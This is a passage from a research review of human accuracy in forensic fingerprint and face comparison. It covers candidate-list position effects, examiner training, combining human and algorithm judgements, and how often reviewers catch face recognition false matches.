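According to Dror and Wertheim, the examiners believed that the comparisons were routine casework. They worked through remote comparison software, which let the researchers change what the examiners saw. But Dror and Wertheim do not report asking the examiners afterwards whether they had suspected a test, so the study has no count of spotted tests like Houston's. The high share of lists with a true match might have been a clue, since CSAFE found that only 20.7% of 11,812 searches by Houston's examiners in 2018 produced even a preliminary match.

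An earlier covert test by Dror gave its participants more warning. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* reports that five experts agreed to be tested without knowing when or whether the test prints would arrive. They received pairs of prints they had matched in old cases, with new and potentially misleading case information, and most changed their minds.

#### Misses and time

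In the first altered-list experiment, examiners missed 27.4% of the true matches, either by ruling them out or by answering "inconclusive". They missed 26.2% of the matches at the very top of the list, 28.3% of those near the top, 31.3% of those near the bottom and 26.3% of those at the very bottom. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The examiners spent significantly more time on the true match when it was first on the list than when it was lower. Faster comparisons were more likely to end in a miss, especially if the match was not at the top.

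Dror and Wertheim give the statistical model behind this last result but not the miss rates it implies. If their times are in seconds, which seems likely, the model predicts that an examiner who spends 30 seconds on a true match will miss it 39% of the time when it is at the top of the list and 49% of the time when it is lower down. At two minutes, the miss rate is about 30% in both positions.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the researchers controlled where the match was but the examiners decided how long to spend on it. An examiner may move on quickly because a pair looks unpromising, in which case the pair's difficulty is partly causing the haste. Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that they found only a correlation between speed and error. In their third experiment, with new prints and another 55,220 comparisons, they again found no overall effect of position on misses,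 and this time they found none on viewing time either. The claim that examiners overlook matches because of their low position on the list is therefore still unproven.

#### False identifications

The examiners in the first experiment made 49 false identifications. In 37 of them, the examiner had marked more than one candidate on the same list as a match, which examiners knew could not be right. Dror and Wertheim think these were probably slips, such as double clicks, though they warn that bias can cause inattention. The other 12 amount to about one false identification for every 300 lists.

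False identifications were concentrated in the first two positions, whether or not the probable slips are counted. Dror and Wertheim attribute this to position, but the software had also rated the top wrong candidates most similar to the crime-scene print, and similarity alone could have misled the examiners.

Dror and Wertheim reply that some of the false identifications occurred on lists where the true match was lower down. If similarity were the cause, they argue, such errors would appear only on lists without the true match. This doesn't follow, because an examiner can be fooled by a lookalike in second place and then miss a smudged true match in eighth. To tell whether similarity or position caused the errors, researchers would have to move the same wrong candidate up and down the list.

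### An open test with the FBI's current database

The experiment's biggest limitation is its database of 3,000 people. Dror and Wertheim point out that it probably contained few prints as misleading as Mayfield's. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) instead used pairs from searches of the FBI's Next Generation Identification system, the successor to the one that produced Mayfield's name. The test was open, and its registration form, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2021), limited participation to examiners who had done independent casework in the previous two years.

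The 156 participants gave 14,224 answers. According to To and Cuellar's (2026) note on the data, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, each was assigned 20 same-source and 80 different-source pairs without being told the proportions. The participants wrongly matched 0.2% of the different-source pairs and wrongly ruled out 4.2% of the same-source pairs. They could also answer "inconclusive" or judge a print to be of no value, and excluding those answers raises the error rates to about 0.3% and 6.3%. The FBI's 2011 study, which used an older and less powerful search system, had rates of 0.1% and 7.5%.

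Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had increased false identifications, and they suggest that some agencies' precautions for these searches may be working. The small rise is hard to interpret because one participant made most of the false identifications. The published percentage implies a total of 18 to 28, so this person made at least ten in about 80 different-source comparisons, a rate above 12%. The other 155 participants had a combined rate of about 0.1% or less. A laboratory that quoted the study's average as its own error rate could therefore be badly wrong about one of its examiners.

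No two participants made the same false identification, although an average of about 75 people judged each different-source pair. Wrong exclusions were more consistent, with 15% reproduced by another examiner. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) had earlier retested 72 examiners in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, with a similar result. No examiner repeated a false identification when shown the same pair again, but examiners repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions.

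This is encouraging for verification, because a second examiner would probably have caught the false identifications. But the participants worked separately, while the FBI's verifier in 2004 knew the first examiner's answer. The study also had only 151 different-source pairs, so few that they may not have included a resemblance as rare as the one between Mayfield's and Daoud's prints.

### What each design can reveal

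The two studies differ in much more than whether the examiners knew about the test.

| | Dror and Wertheim, first experiment | Hicklin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 23 | 156 |
| Knew it was a test | No | Yes |
| Task | Every candidate on a list | Separate pairs |
| Source of wrong candidates | About 3,000 people | FBI national database |
| Same-source pairs wrongly ruled out | About 15% | 4.2% |
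| Same-source pairs called inconclusive | About 13% | 17.5% |
| Same-source pairs with a print of no value | Not an option | 15.8% |
| Different-source pairs wrongly matched | 0.09%, or 0.02% without probable slips | 0.2% |

The most striking difference is that examiners in the blind experiment wrongly ruled out same-source pairs three times as often as examiners who knew they were being tested. Some of these misses could be due to the blind experiment's deliberate use of medium and low-quality prints, or to the 10 or 20 candidates its examiners had to work through for each print. Estimating the effect of blindness would require giving the same lists to similar examiners and telling only some of them about the test.

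The blind experiment had the lower rate of false identifications, probably in part because its small database supplied fewer lookalike prints. Blind testing makes examiners' behaviour more realistic, but it doesn't make the test items more difficult.

The open study is better for comparing examiners and for checking whether different people make the same mistake, because it could give many participants the same pairs. It cannot show how examiners divide their time over a list, or whether they lose concentration near the end. The blind experiment could measure both during what the examiners thought was ordinary work. Neither study tested unsuspecting examiners on full lists from a very large database, the situation in which the FBI misidentified Mayfield.

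### Shuffled lists and hidden ranks

If examiners give too much weight to the top of a list, a laboratory could show them the candidates in random order and hide the ranks and scores. Dror and Wertheim say this would be very simple, but they do not recommend it, because the ranking is also useful. When a search succeeds, the right person is usually at the top.

Their second and third experiments came close to testing shuffling. The researchers randomly rearranged the candidates on some lists but left the ranks and scores in place, so a poor candidate could appear with a high score. In the second experiment, the odds of missing a true match were about 1.5 times as high on these lists as on unshuffled ones. Examiners also made more false identifications on shuffled lists of 10 candidates, but not on shuffled lists of 20. In the third experiment, shuffling had no overall effect on misses.

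These results don't support shuffling, but they aren't a fair test of it either. The examiners didn't know that the order was random, and the scores beside the candidates were now misleading. They might do better if they were told the order was random and the list showed no scores.

Such a list would still have drawbacks. If examiners stop at the first match, a true match that would have been first on a list of 20 would on average fall between tenth and eleventh place after shuffling, so they would have to make many more comparisons to reach it. If they must check every candidate anyway, the number of comparisons would stay the same, but they would have less guidance on which candidates deserve a longer look. In the third experiment, examiners spent more time on candidates with higher scores, which is sensible if the scores are good.

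Hiding the ranks would probably not have protected Mayfield. He was fourth on the list, and the resemblance that misled the examiners would have been just as strong at any rank. Two of the Inspector General's other proposals address that problem more directly. Under the first, an examiner who finds a promising candidate would put that person's print aside and record the features of the crime-scene print before comparing the two in detail. Under the other, the FBI would consider requiring a second independent verification when a case rests on a single print found by a computer search.

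The case for shuffling is therefore too weak to make it standard practice. A laboratory could test shuffling by randomly assigning examiners ranked or unranked lists in blind cases, with candidates from a large database, and comparing misses, false identifications and time spent.

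## Face comparison accuracy by level of training

The fingerprint studies tested people with full forensic training. Training for people who check face search results can range from a two-day course to several years of supervised work. Many organisations treat course attendance as proof of competence, so it matters whether more training leads to better decisions.

### Assessors, reviewers and examiners

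The main guidelines for face comparison come from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), whose members include the FBI, London's Metropolitan Police and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Agencies in many countries accept them as best practice. But Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* that FISWG's training guidelines cite no research showing that the recommended training works.

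In the United States, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), which NIST administers, drafts formal standards on the same subject. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), still the current version, divides the work into assessment, review and examination, from least to most rigorous. The *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2021), also from OSAC, describes the people who do each kind of work, and its *Standard Guide for Mentorship of Facial Comparison Trainees* (2024) proposes how long they should train under a mentor.

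| | Facial assessor | Facial reviewer | Facial examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Comparing a traveller with a passport | Checking a candidate list for leads | Comparing images for use in court |
| Time per decision | Often seconds or minutes | Varies widely | Often days or weeks |
| Check by a second person | Rare | Optional | Expected |
| Work under a mentor | No formal programme | At least 6 months | At least 24 months |

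The guides set no time limits. The figure for examiners comes from *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018).

Under this scheme, the NYPD's facial recognition investigators do the work of facial reviewers, whatever their training. The International Association for Identification (IAI), a professional body for forensic examiners, instead calls people who compare the results of database searches "reviewers" and people who work with other images, such as stills from security cameras, "examiners". A job title is therefore a poor guide to how much training someone has had.

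All three roles are supposed to use the same method, morphological analysis, or comparing faces feature by feature. OSAC allows people to overlay one image on another only as an aid, and rules out measuring distances between features because the results are inconsistent. The roles differ more in training. In the 2021 draft, facial reviewers have to show continuing proficiency in the basics, the tools and the procedures, but have to demonstrate competence in presenting evidence to a court only once. Examiners have to show continuing proficiency in all four areas.

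These training requirements are still proposals. OSAC's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee* page, which includes changes up to August 2026, lists the mentoring guide as under development. The page no longer lists the 2021 training guide, but it does list new drafts on training reviewers and examiners to competency. OSAC (2026) reported in April that FISWG had ten documents out for public comment. The IAI offers no certification in the field.

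Agencies can buy a 16-hour course from Ideal Innovations, the *Facial Examination Introductory Course*, for people who check candidate lists. The company says the course follows FISWG's minimum standard for using a facial recognition system. OSAC proposes six months of training under a mentor for the same work.

### Five groups and twenty hard pairs

Phillips and colleagues gave the same 20 pairs of face photographs to 184 people in five groups. The facial examiners and facial reviewers were working professionals. The super-recognisers, people with unusual natural ability at recognising faces, had either qualified on a standard test or worked in that role, for example for the Metropolitan Police. The fingerprint examiners were a comparison group with forensic training but no training in faces, and the students represented the general public.

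The photographs came from a University of Notre Dame collection of 9,307 images of 507 people. The faces were roughly front-on, but lighting and expression varied. The researchers picked pairs that had misled older algorithms or the better student participants in earlier studies, then used examiners' results from another test to sort these by difficulty. Twelve of the final pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

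The table gives accuracy as the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives the share of each group that scored above the 95th percentile of students. The researchers estimated that percentile by fitting a bell curve to the students' scores.

| Group | People | Time and tools | Median AUC | Above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | Three months, own laboratory and methods | 0.93 | 53% |
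| Facial reviewers | 30 | Three months, own laboratory and methods | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | Three months, software on a computer | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | Three months, software on a computer | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | One session, no tools | 0.68 | About 5% |

Each of the three groups of face specialists did significantly better than the fingerprint examiners and the students. The differences among the specialists were not statistically significant. OSAC cites this study when it says that super-recognisers are "equally as accurate" as trained examiners and reviewers, but that overstates the result. The study included only 13 super-recognisers, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and their median was 0.10 below the examiners'.

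Every specialist group included at least one person who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included at least one person with a perfect score. Some of this spread is probably chance, because the test had only 20 pairs. The AUC compares each of the 12 same-source pairs with each of the eight different-source pairs, for 96 comparisons in total. Someone who rates a single different-source pair above all the same-source pairs gets 12 of these comparisons wrong, which lowers their AUC by 0.125, twice the gap between the median examiner and the median facial reviewer.

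Examiners rarely made confident mistakes. They gave the highest rating, +3, to 0.9% of different-source pairs (about four of 456 judgements) and the lowest, −3, to 1.8% of same-source pairs (about 12 of 684). Facial reviewers had similar rates. Super-recognisers made confident false matches about as rarely, but they confidently ruled out the right person more often. Caution may partly explain the professionals' record, since those with forensic training used the two extreme ratings less often than super-recognisers and students did.

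### An open test with generous conditions

The test was not blind, because participants downloaded the face pairs for a study they had agreed to join and knew that someone would score their answers. The researchers settled on 20 pairs in three months after asking facial examiners how many comparisons they would be willing to do. This schedule let examiners work much as they would on a court case.

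The conditions were least realistic for the facial reviewers, who normally make faster, less rigorous comparisons but had the same three months as the examiners. Their median of 0.87 therefore measures their performance without time pressure, and they may well do worse on an ordinary shift.

The task also left out much of what makes a police search hard. Participants judged separate pairs of photographs instead of a candidate list, and in 60% of the pairs both photographs showed the same person. All the photographs came from a good digital camera. Phillips and colleagues call for further tests with low-quality images, video, different viewing angles and more diverse faces.

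### Examiners against the clock

An earlier study, *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison* (White, Phillips and colleagues, 2015), gave everyone the same amount of time. It tested 27 examiners and 14 other attendees at a FISWG meeting at the FBI Academy in Virginia in May 2014. The other attendees were mostly managers, technical experts and administrators who did not examine faces in their daily work. The study also tested 32 students.

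Examiners, the other attendees and students took three tests, one of them under four conditions, which gave six sets of results. Examiners were the most accurate in all six, followed by the other attendees and then the students. In the condition closest to forensic practice, participants saw 84 pairs for up to 30 seconds each. Individual examiners had an average AUC of 0.936. Averaging the ratings of two of the other attendees, or of four students, gave about the same accuracy.

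The examiners outperformed the students by a wider margin with 30 seconds to compare the faces than with two. At two seconds, the examiners were not significantly better than the other attendees. Turning the faces upside down also reduced the examiners' accuracy less than the students'. Towler and colleagues take this as a sign that examiners rely more on individual features and less on the overall look of a face.

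Super-recognisers, by contrast, seem to use a fast, intuitive process. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, a later paper based on the same test, reports that they were already highly accurate after two seconds. OSAC does not recognise this kind of whole-face comparison as a method. But an agency that needs hundreds of quick decisions might get more from super-recognisers than from examiners who have no time to use their training.

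The examiners in the 2015 study were not a typical sample, because the researchers chose the meeting to test people who met the highest international standards. But 30 seconds is far less than an examiner would spend on a real case, so Phillips and colleagues regard the results as a lower limit on what examiners can do.

### Averaging two judgements

A laboratory can have two people rate a pair of faces separately and average their ratings, instead of having the second person verify the first one's answer. In the 2018 data, the average of two facial reviewers was as accurate as a single median examiner, with an AUC of 0.93. Groups of four examiners or three super-recognisers reached a median AUC of 1.0. Groups of ten students reached only 0.88, which is lower than the single median examiner.

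An AUC of 1.0 means that some cut-off would separate all the same-source pairs from all the different-source pairs. The group might not have chosen that cut-off in advance, so false matches could still occur in practice.

Phillips and colleagues also averaged people's ratings with the scores of four algorithms. The algorithms' own AUCs rose from 0.68 for one published in 2015 to 0.96 for the best from 2017. All four are now long out of date, so these scores don't show how people compare with current software. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores gave a median AUC of 1.0, significantly better than combining two examiners. This suggests that the examiners and the algorithm tended to make different mistakes. Combining an examiner with the 2015 algorithm did not help.

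#### When the average is worse

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, went back to the data from both studies to find out when averaging works. Before they could average a person and an algorithm, they had to put both on the same scale. For the ratings from −3 to +3, the conversion is:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score) × 6 − 3

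Suppose an algorithm's scores run from 0.2 to 0.8 and it gives one pair 0.7. The rescaled score is 2. If a person rates the same pair −1, the average is 0.5, slightly in favour of a match.

The researchers defined the benefit of a partnership as the AUC of the averaged ratings minus the AUC of the more accurate partner. The benefit shrank as the gap in accuracy between the partners grew, and became negative for large gaps. Under what they call the proximal accuracy rule, two judgements should be combined only if the two judges are about equally accurate. The correlation between gap and benefit was −0.74 for pairs of people and −0.90 for people paired with an algorithm on the 84-pair test.

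A person who is less accurate than the algorithm can still improve the result, as long as the gap is not too wide. The researchers looked for the gap at which using the algorithm alone became better than averaging the two.

| | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 184 |
| Algorithm alone (AUC) | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Widest gap at which to average | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| Lowest human AUC worth including | 0.855 | 0.770 |
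| Mean AUC, everyone averaged with the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Mean AUC, only people within the gap averaged | 0.969 | 0.975 |

On the 20-pair test, averaging each person's responses with the algorithm's gave a lower mean accuracy than using the algorithm alone. On the 84-pair test it raised the mean, but 18 of the 73 partnerships did worse than the algorithm alone. Adding a human check can therefore reduce accuracy even if the person never sees the algorithm's answer and so cannot be swayed by it.

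The exact limits are of little use to a police force. They differ by a factor of two between the tests, and the researchers measured the gains on the same people and images they had used to set the limits, so the gains would probably be smaller with other people and images. The algorithms are also old, dating from 2015 and 2017. The 2015 algorithm scored 0.947 on the 84-pair test but only 0.68 on the 20 hard pairs, so an AUC means little apart from the test it came from. If current software scored 0.99 on a set of images, a less accurate person could raise the AUC by at most 0.01.

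The general rule is more useful. To apply it, an agency has to test the accuracy of each reviewer. It would also have to change how reviewers work, because a judgement about a candidate the software has already selected is not independent in the way these calculations require.

### What short courses achieve

Towler and colleagues reviewed eleven professional courses. Police, passport, border and intelligence agencies in Australia, Finland, the UK and the US provided nine, and a private biometrics company provided the other two. Most took a day or less. All eleven taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison and included practice with feedback. Only two mentioned studies of how often people get face comparisons wrong.

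The researchers then measured trainees' accuracy before and after four of the courses. They compared the trainees with control groups that took unrelated training or, for the longest course, training already known to be ineffective.

| Course | Trainees | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | None on three tests |
| Half a day in person | 204 staff at an Australian agency | None on three tests |
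| Three days in person | 32 staff at a UK police service | Small gains on two tests, none on casework images |

The results for the half-day course suggest that it had no benefit, not just that the study failed to detect one. Depending on the test, the data were between 5 and 14 times more likely if the course had no effect than if it had one. Yet 93% of the trainees believed they had improved, compared with 31% of the control group, who had taken a course on resolving conflicts. Reviewers' confidence in their training is therefore poor evidence that it worked.

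The three-day course introduced the methods that forensic examiners use. Afterwards, trainees scored 93% on a standard test that uses good photographs taken on the same day. They scored 72% on a test that paired clear images, such as mugshots, with poorer ones, such as security camera stills, and the control group of students scored 71%. Towler and colleagues suggest that the poorer images may not have shown enough detail for close comparison to help. If so, the course improved performance mainly on images that are clearer than many police work with.

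OSAC's *Evaluation into the validity of facial comparison training methods* (2023) lists three kinds of instruction with some evidence that they help: telling trainees after each comparison whether they were right, having them work in pairs, and giving them a checklist of facial features. Working in pairs can have a lasting effect, since weaker performers who had worked with stronger ones did better on later tests.

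Sorting faces or features into types, such as round or square faces, does not improve accuracy. Many of the courses in the 2019 review taught it, but OSAC's 2022 guide advises against relying on it because different people classify the same face differently. Basic lessons in anatomy and photography have also shown no notable benefit.

OSAC warns that this research used students and other people who do not compare faces for a living, so the methods that helped them may not help working staff. It calls the lack of validated training a major gap in knowledge. The evidence against short courses is stronger, because 236 participants in the 2019 study were actual trainees.

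Experience alone does not seem to make up for weak training. Towler and colleagues cite four studies of facial reviewers, such as border staff, that found no link between years in the job and accuracy. Reviewers do fast, high-volume work and usually get less mentoring and feedback than examiners. People who never learn which of their decisions were wrong have little chance to correct bad habits.

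### Does "trained" mean "accurate"?

Examiners are clearly better than students at comparing faces, but the two groups differ in more than training. Examiners may have chosen the work, or got the job, because they were already good at it. They also have more practice and probably more motivation. In the 2018 study, the examiners also had three months and professional tools, while the students had one session.

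In that study, super-recognisers did well with no formal training in face comparison. Fingerprint examiners, who were trained in a different subject, did better than students, though they had extra time, which may explain some of the difference. *Jack of all trades, master of one*, a study of 85 face, fingerprint and firearms examiners, found that each group was best in its own field but also beat novices in the others. Practice in careful comparison might carry over between fields, or these jobs might attract people who are already good at it.

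Other evidence suggests that training matters. Examiners benefit more from extra time and lose less accuracy when faces are upside down, and their ratings of individual features are a better guide to whether two faces match. Towler and colleagues argue that talent or motivation would not explain these differences. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* likewise attributes specialists' proficiency to rigorous training and experience "rather than innate ability alone". But the three-day course raised scores on some tests without producing any of these differences. If training is the cause, it probably takes much longer than three days, and the long mentoring programmes still need a before-and-after test.

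Even if long training raises average accuracy, it does not guarantee that a particular person is accurate. In the 2018 study, 47% of examiners and 64% of facial reviewers scored at or below the 95th percentile of students. In the 2015 study, the researchers drew one examiner and one student at random 100 times and compared their scores on the 30-second test. The examiner did better 82 times. When the comparison was with one of the other attendees instead of a student, the examiner did better only 62 times.

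OSAC's 2021 draft advises agencies to test people's aptitude before hiring or training them, and to keep testing them as they learn. Agencies could learn more by doing this, because the first score would show what a recruit could already do and later scores would show any improvement. They would need a comparison group, because people may do better on a second test just from having taken the first. Each test would also need enough pairs to distinguish one person's ability from another's, which 20 pairs can do only roughly.

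## How well people catch a face recognition system's mistakes

Most of the face tests described so far used separate pairs of photographs. In a police search, the reviewer instead gets a list of lookalikes, which may not include the right person.

### Passport photographs in lists of eight

The Australian Passport Office uses facial recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. Software compares each new photograph with those of existing passport holders, and an officer checks the closest faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people do this job. They ran real application photographs through the same software, which searched more than a million passport images and returned the eight most similar strangers for each applicant. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the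 lowest-ranked stranger with an earlier passport photograph of the applicant. Participants saw the faces in shuffled order and had to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant was not there.

Three groups took the test, with up to 18 seconds for each list. The 24 passport officers had limited training but checked an average of 60 such lists a day at work. They got 48.1% of the lists right, about the same as 48 students and members of the public with no training (47.6%). Seven specialist examiners, who investigated suspected fraud, got 69.1% right.

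Half of the lists did not contain the applicant, so a participant who rejected every list would have scored 50% without ever catching a fraud. The kinds of error therefore matter more than the total scores. When the applicant was absent, any choice was a false match, and the examiners made this mistake about 25 percentage points less often than the other two groups. When the applicant was present, the examiners found the right face 18 points more often and picked a stranger 20 points less often, but they were just as likely as the other groups to answer that nobody matched.

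The examiners' advantage was therefore in rejecting lookalikes, which protects innocent people in a police search. The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were only seven examiners. On lists without the applicant, their lead over the passport officers was borderline statistically significant. In Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), one of the researchers wrote that the average person who reviews such lists chooses the wrong face 40% of the time.

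Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%. A later study, *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, used a new version of the test to work out how the passport office should select people for this task.

White and colleagues suggest halving a system's benchmark score to estimate its accuracy with a human operator. This is too simple, because the benchmark covers only searches in which the person is in the database, while the human operators' error rate of about 50% is an average across lists with and without the applicant. Some of the lists may also have been unusually hard, because the researchers inserted the applicant's earlier photograph whether or not the software would have ranked it in the top eight. For adults, that photograph was almost ten years old on average.

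A third of the applicants were children aged 6 to 13, but this explains little of the poor result. In a separate experiment, 36 students with no time limit got 45.1% of the adult lists and 39.0% of the child lists right. The photographs had passed a passport office's quality checks, which few stills from security cameras would pass.

### Longer lists, better software and bigger databases

*Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) tested how the length of a candidate list affects the people reviewing it, first with inexperienced people and then with experienced reviewers. In both groups, lists of 100 faces led to more false matches and fewer correct ones than shorter lists. People also took longer and felt less sure of their answers. The experienced reviewers were Australian government staff who compared faces for a living and saw lists of 10, 50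 or 100 faces, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026).

Longer candidate lists should produce more false matches. If a reviewer had a hypothetical 0.5% chance of wrongly accepting any one stranger, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 5% on a list of 10, 22% on a list of 50 and 39% on a list of 100. The real increase should be smaller, because faces further down the list look less like the probe.

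Those extra faces also bring little benefit if the software is good. In a government benchmark that White and colleagues cite, leading algorithms searched 1.6 million police mugshots and put the right person in the top ten in 80% to 97% of searches. Extending the list from 10 to 100 could have helped in at most 3% to 20% of those searches, and would have added about 90 wrong faces to every list. The best algorithms have improved since then, so the case for long lists is now weaker.

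Heyer and colleagues also found that people who answered correctly tended to answer quickly, while people whose first search of the list failed fell back on guessing. But among fingerprint examiners, faster comparisons were more likely to end in a miss. A supervisor therefore can't identify careless reviewers by speed alone.

Police candidate lists can be much longer than any in these experiments. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes the search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan. Two algorithms searched about 49 million photographs, and each returned 243 candidates. Williams's expired driving licence photograph was ninth on one list and absent from the other. His current licence photograph was also in the database but appeared on neither list, which was a reason to doubt the match. The analyst chose Williams, reporting several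 features that matched a poor-quality probe image. The length of the list probably wasn't to blame, since Williams would also have been on a list of ten.

More accurate software can make a reviewer's task harder. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared candidate lists from older algorithms with lists from newer ones that use deep learning. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, people who checked the newer lists were worse both at picking out the right person and at rejecting lists that did not contain that person. The newer algorithms are better at measuring resemblance, so the wrong candidates they return look more like the person being sought.

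A reviewer's score on lists from one algorithm may therefore not hold after the agency upgrades its software. The passport results came from software that predates these improvements, so officers might do even worse on lists from a current system. That is not a reason to keep old software, which is less likely to find the right person.

A bigger database also contains more convincing lookalikes, as with fingerprints. In the passport test, people were slightly more accurate with applicants whom the researchers classed as non-Caucasian (52.3%) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%). White and colleagues suggest this may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more people to choose from when it looked for strangers who resembled a Caucasian applicant.

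Argueta and colleagues tested the effect of database size directly, though with mock witnesses instead of reviewers. They had 104 students learn a man's face and then look for him among six photographs. In some line-ups, they replaced him with the stranger whom an algorithm rated most similar to him. Students picked that stranger in 8% to 9% of line-ups when he came from a gallery of 500 or 5,000 images, and in 20% when he came from a gallery of about 24,000, compared with an average of about 8% for each of the other five faces.

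The rates don't apply to police reviewers, because the students relied on memory, while a reviewer can compare two photographs side by side, and because the experiment used only eight men as suspects. But the software chose the lookalikes much as it would in a police search, and the Michigan database was about 2,000 times as large as the experiment's largest gallery.

### The false matches of four commercial algorithms

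A test that uses a candidate list measures the software and the reviewer together. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of how often people notice when a current commercial algorithm wrongly declares that two photographs show the same person. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the study, which tested 801 untrained volunteers on the errors of four algorithms, labelled A to D.

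An algorithm's false match rate is the share of comparisons of two different people that score above its threshold, so a stricter threshold gives a lower rate. The researchers found the thresholds that gave each algorithm false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. At all four, each algorithm missed no more than about 1% of true matches.

The photographs showed 2,087 people facing the camera in good light with neutral expressions. They form about 2.2 million pairs of different people, so for each algorithm roughly 2,000 pairs should score between the first and second thresholds, 200 between the second and third, and 20 between the third and fourth. The researchers left out pairs of twins and took the three highest-scoring pairs from each of these three bands.

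Each volunteer saw the nine different-person pairs from one algorithm and three same-person pairs. The same-person pairs were also difficult, because they were the lowest-scoring true matches above the strictest threshold. Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection. The volunteers had no time limit, though most finished all 12 pairs within ten minutes.

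| False match rates in the band | Different-person pairs accepted | D-prime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

Volunteers accepted only 67% of the same-person pairs. The d-prime in every row uses this figure, so d-prime falls only because people accepted more of the wrong matches. The lookalikes in the strictest band were clearly harder than the pairs in a standard face-matching test, whose short and long forms have a d-prime of 1.64 to 1.75. The test's makers chose its pairs using human judgement as well as an algorithm.

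Edakoth and colleagues found that the rate at which people detected false matches fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest setting, while the share of false matches they accepted more than doubled. At one point they write that the detection rate "dropped by more than half", which doesn't match these results.

#### Are some algorithms easier to check?

In the strictest band, volunteers wrongly accepted about 16% of the pairs from algorithm A, 17% from D, 24% from B and 29% from C, even though the algorithms perform about equally well on their own. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies consider how well people catch an algorithm's errors when they choose software.

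The idea is sensible, but these results are too limited to guide a purchase. About 200 people judged each algorithm's errors, so the percentages are fairly precise for those particular pairs. But the strictest band included only three pairs from each algorithm, and one unusually deceptive pair could account for much of the gap. The algorithms did not differ significantly in the middle band. A fair comparison would need dozens of pairs from each algorithm.

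### What the threshold and the reviewer achieve together

A strict threshold leaves far fewer errors for people to catch, although they catch a smaller share of them. The combined effect is easiest to see across a million comparisons between different people.

At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the software passes 1,000 false matches. Of these, 900 fall in the loosest band, where reviewers accept 8.5%, or about 77. Another 90 fall in the middle band, where reviewers accept about 9. The remaining 10 score above the 1-in-100,000 threshold, and reviewers accept about 2 of them. In total, reviewers accept about 88 false matches.

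| False match rate at the threshold | False matches from the software | Survivors after review | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 88 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 11 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About 2 | 21% |

Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest makes the reviewer more than twice as likely to miss each remaining false match. Even so, the number missed falls from about 88 to about 2. The software's false matches fall by a factor of 100 and the missed ones by a factor of about 40, so the reviewer's higher miss rate cancels only part of the gain.

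These counts are probably too high, because the researchers sampled the hardest pairs in each band. In the loosest band, 8.5% is the acceptance rate for the top three of about 2,000 pairs, and most of the others would be easier to reject. However, the calculation also lowers the counts by assuming that the roughly one pair in a million scoring above the study's highest threshold is no harder than the pairs just below it.

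By these figures, a human check is a poor substitute for a strict threshold. With the strict threshold and no human check, the software would pass 10 false matches per million comparisons and keep about 99% of the true ones. With the loose threshold and an untrained reviewer, about 88 false matches per million would remain, and a third of the true matches would be lost if reviewers accepted them at the rate in the study. Adding a human check to the strict threshold would cut the false matches from 10 to about 2 per million, but would also lose some true matches.

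Human review would probably lose less than a third of true matches in practice. The same-person pairs in the study were the hardest that still passed the strictest threshold. Each volunteer also saw three different-person pairs for every same-person pair, which may have encouraged them to answer "different".

A police search involves far more comparisons than a passport gate, where the software compares a traveller with one photograph. Britain's national database has over 16.5 million records, so even a threshold that wrongly matches only 1 in a million pairs of strangers would let through about 16 strangers per search. The top candidates on a British list are therefore likely to be more convincing than almost any pair in this study. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse on such faces, but their collection of photographs was too small to test this.

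### When reviewers see the algorithm's answer

The volunteers in the 2026 study did not know how the algorithm had scored each pair, but a police reviewer knows at least that the software picked out every face on the list. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin measured how much this kind of knowledge sways people in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020).

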